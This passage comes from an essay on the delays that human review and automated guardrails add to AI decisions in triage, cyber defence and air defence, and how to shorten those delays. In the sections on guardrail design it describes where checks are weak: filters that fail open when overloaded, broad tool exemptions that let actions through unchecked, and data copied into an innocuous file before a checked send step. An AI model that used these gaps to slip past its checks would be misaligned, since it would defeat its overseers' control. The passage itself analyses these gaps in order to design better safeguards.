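Written cases are tidier than real patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and compared the models' ratings with those of the doctors on duty. The best model scored 0.467 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors did. Between 2 and 10 per cent of the answers were unusable, for instance because they named a clinic that did not exist. In a live system,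 someone would have had to redo those cases.

Real triage also happens through conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models conversations between nurses and patients, one part at a time. The best model scored 0.295 on the same kind of scale, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929. The models tended to keep relying on the patient's first complaint when later answers should have changed the rating.

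The most urgent patients can be the hardest for a model to place. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash assigned 78 per cent of ESI level 1 patients, who need resuscitation, to level 2. Level 2 patients are still seen quickly, but a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait even ten minutes.

### Review where staff are scarce

These results support having a clinician check an AI's ratings. Nedos and colleagues recommend using the models only under supervision, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reaches a similar conclusion about six current models, even though those models rated 89 per cent of its cases correctly.

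But the reviewer can be wrong too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave 53.1 per cent of children the same rating as a physician, compared with 76.1 per cent for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0 per cent for Grok 3. A nurse who overruled ChatGPT whenever they disagreed would have made its ratings match the physician's less often. Physicians can also be wrong, and results may differ in other children's departments. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), which used notes from 228,104 visits, found that GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent of two children only 73 per cent of the time.

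The objection to review is strongest in places with too few people to do it. Even a brief check can add considerably to waiting times if the reviewer is already busy. Suppose a triage nurse needs an average of five minutes per patient, or 12 patients an hour. If eight patients arrive each hour, the queue formula used earlier for approvers gives an average of 15 minutes from arrival to the end of triage. Adding a 10-second confirmation for each patient raises this to 16.6 minutes. If 11 patients arrive each hour, the same confirmation raises the average from 60 to 98 minutes.

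A real department would usually call in help or work faster before the average wait grew that long. The primary care review offers some support for the objection, because one of its studies found that AI triage shortened the time to appropriate care during the COVID-19 surge, and none reported a serious injury due to the AI.

Nurses at Noora Health, an organisation that supports families in India, answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, many of them about mothers and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which a language model picks out the symptoms in each message, and fixed rules written by clinicians then determine whether they amount to an emergency. The system has processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7 per cent of them. Nurses can report missed emergencies and false alarms, and clinicians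 have added 48 rules since the system went into use.

If a nurse spent 30 seconds confirming every rating, 50,000 messages a month would take 417 hours, the work of two or three full-time nurses. Confirming only the flagged messages would take about 78 hours, but nobody would then check the messages in which the system had missed an emergency. The nurses would otherwise spend this time answering questions, so a family with a sick baby might wait longer for advice while a nurse checked the rating of another family's message.

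## Ways to keep a check and shorten its delay

Many ways of speeding up a check reduce protection, and this would happen if Noora Health's nurses confirmed only the flagged messages. The speed argument's fourth premise is that no faster arrangement gives the same protection, so each arrangement has to be judged by how much waiting it removes and how many errors it lets through.

### Running the input filter beside the model

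An input filter usually finishes before the model starts. The two can also start together, with the application holding back the answer until the filter finishes. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, a manual page for software that connects applications to many companies' models, describes a setting for this called "during_call".

In the earlier example of a doctor's question, the model finished its answer after 5.88 seconds. GuardReasoner's 4.4-second check of the prompt would raise that to about 10.3 seconds if it ran first, but would add nothing if it ran while the model was generating its answer. Even then, the doctor would wait 4.4 seconds for the first words, instead of 0.2.

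For a chatbot that only writes text, this protects the user just as well as checking first, because nobody sees the answer to a blocked prompt. The fourth premise therefore fails for this kind of filter. If the filter blocks one prompt in 200, at most about half a per cent of the model's computation is wasted.

Running the filter alongside an agent is riskier, because the agent may act before the filter finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends running the filter first when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky. As a compromise, developers can let the agent read and plan while the filter runs, and hold back only its first action with outside effects by attaching a check to the tool that performs it. They may need that check anyway in OpenAI's software, because when agents pass work along a chain, the input filter runs only for the first one.

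Some checks have to run before the model receives the prompt because they change the text. Removing patients' names is pointless if the model has already received them. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's Guardrails library, masking therefore happens before the model call, while the check for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) runs at the same time as the call.

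Several checks can also run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that this can give wrong results if one check alters the input, because the outcome then depends on which check finishes first.

### Stopping an answer partway

An output filter can scan an answer while the user reads it. By default, Amazon's cloud service holds back each piece of an answer until the filter has scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately, so the filter adds no delay, but the user may see unsafe text before the service cuts off the rest. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information.

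Microsoft's *Content streaming* sets a limit of about 1,000 characters between the offending text and the filter's signal. That is roughly 250 tokens, or nearly 5 seconds of writing at 19 ms per token. In Microsoft's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags a 991-character passage.

Microsoft suggests asynchronous filtering for internal tools and creative writing, and the slower default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It also recommends that applications using asynchronous filtering remove flagged text from the screen. Removing the text would not help if a dispatcher had already read a wrong instruction aloud to a caller.

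### Reviewing after the event

A check that runs after the action adds no delay, but it can only limit or repair the damage. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an "inspect only" mode, in which the company's filter, Model Armor, looks for violations without blocking anything. The command that turns on the filter for a whole project uses this mode by default. Customers also have to turn on logging to see the results, so a customer who left both settings unchanged would have no record of the violations that the filter let through.

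A late review is more useful when people can still undo the action. Someone can reconnect a laptop that was wrongly cut off from the network, but millions of computers had already crashed by the time CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update.

A review can also stop a mistake from recurring. Suppose a triage program makes an error that affects 1 in 100 patients in a department that sees 300 a day. Reviewers who recognised the error at the end of the first day could stop it after about three patients. With monthly reviews, it would affect about 90.

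### Strict checks for irreversible actions

Another way to save time is to check only the actions that could do lasting harm. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode doesn't run its classifier on tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. If an agent makes 200 calls and 180 of them only read, checking just the other 20 at 0.6 seconds each cuts the total checking time from two minutes to 12 seconds.

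The protection then depends on how well the actions are sorted. Reading a password file changes nothing, but the agent could leak the password in its next call. In the auditor example from the study of approval screens, the agent copied raw invoices into a file with an ordinary name before it asked to send the file. A check on the sending step would need a record of the earlier steps to catch this.

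A single overly broad exemption can also defeat the check. For example, if a user has told Claude Code to always allow a tool that can run any code, almost any action could go through that tool unchecked. Auto mode therefore drops rules known to have this effect.

Claude Code users can also add their own checks, called hooks, and limit them to certain commands. When the program can't work out which commands a line would run, it runs the hook anyway. Anthropic still warns that this matching is imperfect and advises using the permission system to block anything that must never happen.

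### Rules with limits of place, time and target

When people approve actions in advance, software only has to compare a few facts at the time of action, without waiting for a human decision. For authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends checking each sensitive action against a written scope that covers the target, the details of the action, who requested it and the agreed period of work. The software should refuse anything outside the scope, and pause for a person to decide if the action is ambiguous or high-risk.

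A hospital could write a similar rule for its own cyber defence. It might let software disconnect up to ten laptops an hour in the administrative offices between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., but never a machine on the wards. If an attacker faked forty intrusions at once, the software would disconnect at most ten office laptops and send the other alarms to a person. No one would check the cases within the rule before the software acted, so a false alarm at midnight would still disconnect an office laptop.

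### A tested local model

A local model protects a team against delays when a hosted model wrongly refuses a request or the network connection fails. Vetting one before an incident, as Hugging Face advises, means the team doesn't have to choose, download and test it during the emergency. Starting the model can still take time. If its files total 400 gigabytes and the disk reads 2 gigabytes a second, loading takes 200 seconds, so a team that expects to need the model sooner should keep it running.

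The hardware may be too expensive for a small organisation. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether it was worth building this capability without a large server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers. A model that fits on small machines may still run slowly, so a team should time it on a realistic set of logs.

An organisation that runs a local model gives up the provider's classifiers and monitoring. It can replace some of that protection by limiting access to the response team, recording every request and disconnecting the machine from the internet. Using the local model only after a refusal or an outage also keeps the provider's safeguards for everyday work.

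### When the check itself times out

A check can crash, lose its connection or take too long, and the designer has to decide in advance what happens then. A system that "fails open" lets the action go ahead unchecked, while one that "fails closed" blocks it.

Several widely used products fail open. If Microsoft's content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it. The response has the normal success code, and the warning "The contents are not filtered" appears only in a separate field, so an application that ignores that field will treat the answer as safe. Google Cloud skips its Model Armor filter if it is unreachable or has an internal error. In Claude Code, a hook that relies on a disconnected server produces an error but doesn't stop the action. WSO2, which makes software for managing connections between programs, offers failing open as an option.

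OpenAI's Guardrails library lets a request through by default if a check fails to run, but has a strict mode that raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure", so a developer choosing by name could easily pick the wrong one for a dangerous action. For security work, OpenAI advises blocking the action if the review times out.

The right choice depends on the harm from each kind of error. If *p* is the probability that the proposed action is wrong, failing open does less harm when:

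*p* × harm from a wrong action < (1 − *p*) × harm from withholding a right one

Suppose a system's proposals are wrong 2 per cent of the time, and it proposes starting chest compressions. Unnecessary compressions do 1 unit of harm, and withholding necessary ones does 100. Each time the check times out, failing open (starting compressions anyway) causes an average of 0.02 units of harm, and failing closed (withholding them) causes an average of 98.

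Now suppose the same system proposes wiping a server. Wiping the wrong one does 10,000 units of harm, while leaving an infected one until a person can look at it does 10. At the same error rate as before, failing open causes an average of 200 units of harm and failing closed causes 9.8, so failing closed is now the better setting.

The error rate may also be higher among requests that time out. Long or unusual requests tend to take longest to check, and an attacker who knows that a system fails open may overload the check. If the system fails closed, the same attack could stop legitimate work.

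A backup check can reduce both risks. For example, GuardReasoner and the much faster Llama Guard 3 could start together, and the system could use Llama Guard 3's verdict if GuardReasoner hadn't finished after one second. The wait would never exceed a second as long as the faster check worked. Spare machines also help. At Uber, Pal and colleagues route each check only to working machines, so one machine's failure reduces capacity without stopping the others.

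A time limit on each check doesn't always limit the total wait. Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, but it runs at most 12 model-calling hooks at once, and each hook's time limit starts only when that hook starts running. If 24 of these hooks took 25 seconds each, the last would finish after 50 seconds, although none had exceeded a 30-second limit.

### Three hard cases

The table applies these arrangements to three emergencies. The missile flies at 1,700 m/s, which left 5.1 seconds of slack in the earlier example. The intruder breaks out after 27 seconds, which leaves 17 seconds if the alarm sounds after 10. The American Heart Association's standards allow 90 seconds to recognise the cardiac arrest and 150 seconds to the first compression.

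| Case | Fits inside the window | Must happen beforehand | Can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 16 seconds away | Comparing the track with the firing rules; a 50 ms filter; a button press by an operator who is ready (0.4 s) | Writing the firing rules; marking safe corridors for friendly aircraft; practising changes of firing mode | Checking the track until the interceptor hits; studying the recordings |
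| 27-second breakout | A guard-model check (0.6 s); a quick approval (8 s), if someone is at the screen | Deciding which machines software may disconnect; measuring false alarms; preparing a local model | Reconnecting machines; analysing logs; deciding whether to shut down important servers |
| Cardiac arrest call | A 50 ms filter on the alert; brief questions about consciousness and breathing | Deciding which alerts justify immediate CPR instructions; training dispatchers; testing the filter on old calls | Confirming the arrest while the caller gives CPR; reviewing the recording |

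In the missile case, the ship can fire as soon as possible while software keeps comparing the track with the firing rules for most of the interceptor's 5-second flight. If the target turns out to be friendly, the software can make the interceptor destroy itself. This requires an interceptor that can self-destruct on command, and a mistaken command would let a real missile through. Such a check might have saved the Tornado in 2003, but only if the Patriot system had reclassified the aircraft before the interceptor arrived.

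Servers are the hardest part of the breakout case, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. If the company leaves the decision to disconnect a server to a person, an intruder who can make that move in 27 seconds may reach another machine before anyone acts.

In the cardiac arrest case, the dispatcher can start the CPR instructions first so that the 10-second confirmation doesn't delay them, at little risk to the patient. But a dispatcher counting compressions aloud can't ask many questions, so a colleague listening to the call may have to handle the confirmation.

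### Cases nobody foresaw

All three cases rely heavily on decisions made in advance, but planners can't foresee everything. Michael made this objection to a list of exceptions for the Pentagon. Pal and colleagues found the same kind of problem at Uber, where nobody could list every legitimate request, and incomplete lists of permitted requests often blocked legitimate ones.

A list of prohibitions has the opposite weakness, because it lets through anything its writers didn't think of. Pal and colleagues tested both kinds of list on messages to agents for office work, banking and travel. With only a list of prohibited requests, the guard caught 14.5 per cent of requests that fell outside the agent's job. With a list of permitted requests, it caught 83.3 per cent. After the researchers studied the permitted list's mistakes and revised it once, the figure rose to 93.5 per cent. Both before and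 after the revision, the guard wrongly blocked just under 4 per cent of legitimate requests. These were written test messages rather than emergencies, but the result suggests that rehearsal can make an advance rule much better.

Uber also tests each new list on real traffic. The list first runs in shadow mode, and engineers compare its output with that of the current list. It then applies to a limited share of traffic, and the engineers restore the old list if the results get worse. A person has to approve every list before it goes live. A hospital or an air defence unit could test its rules in the same way, by running them alongside the staff for some months and examining each disagreement.

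Advance approval is also safer when it is narrow. In 2003, the Patriot system's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a Tornado aircraft fitted it. A rule limited to the anti-radiation missiles Iraq might have had, with an expiry date, would have approved less. Commanders also need a working link to the people applying a rule so that they can withdraw it quickly.

Narrow rules leave more cases to a person, and some of those will arrive with 16 seconds left. Planners can decide in advance whether the system should act or hold back when an unforeseen case fits no rule and nobody answers. They need to compare the harm of acting with the harm of holding back, as they do for a check that times out.
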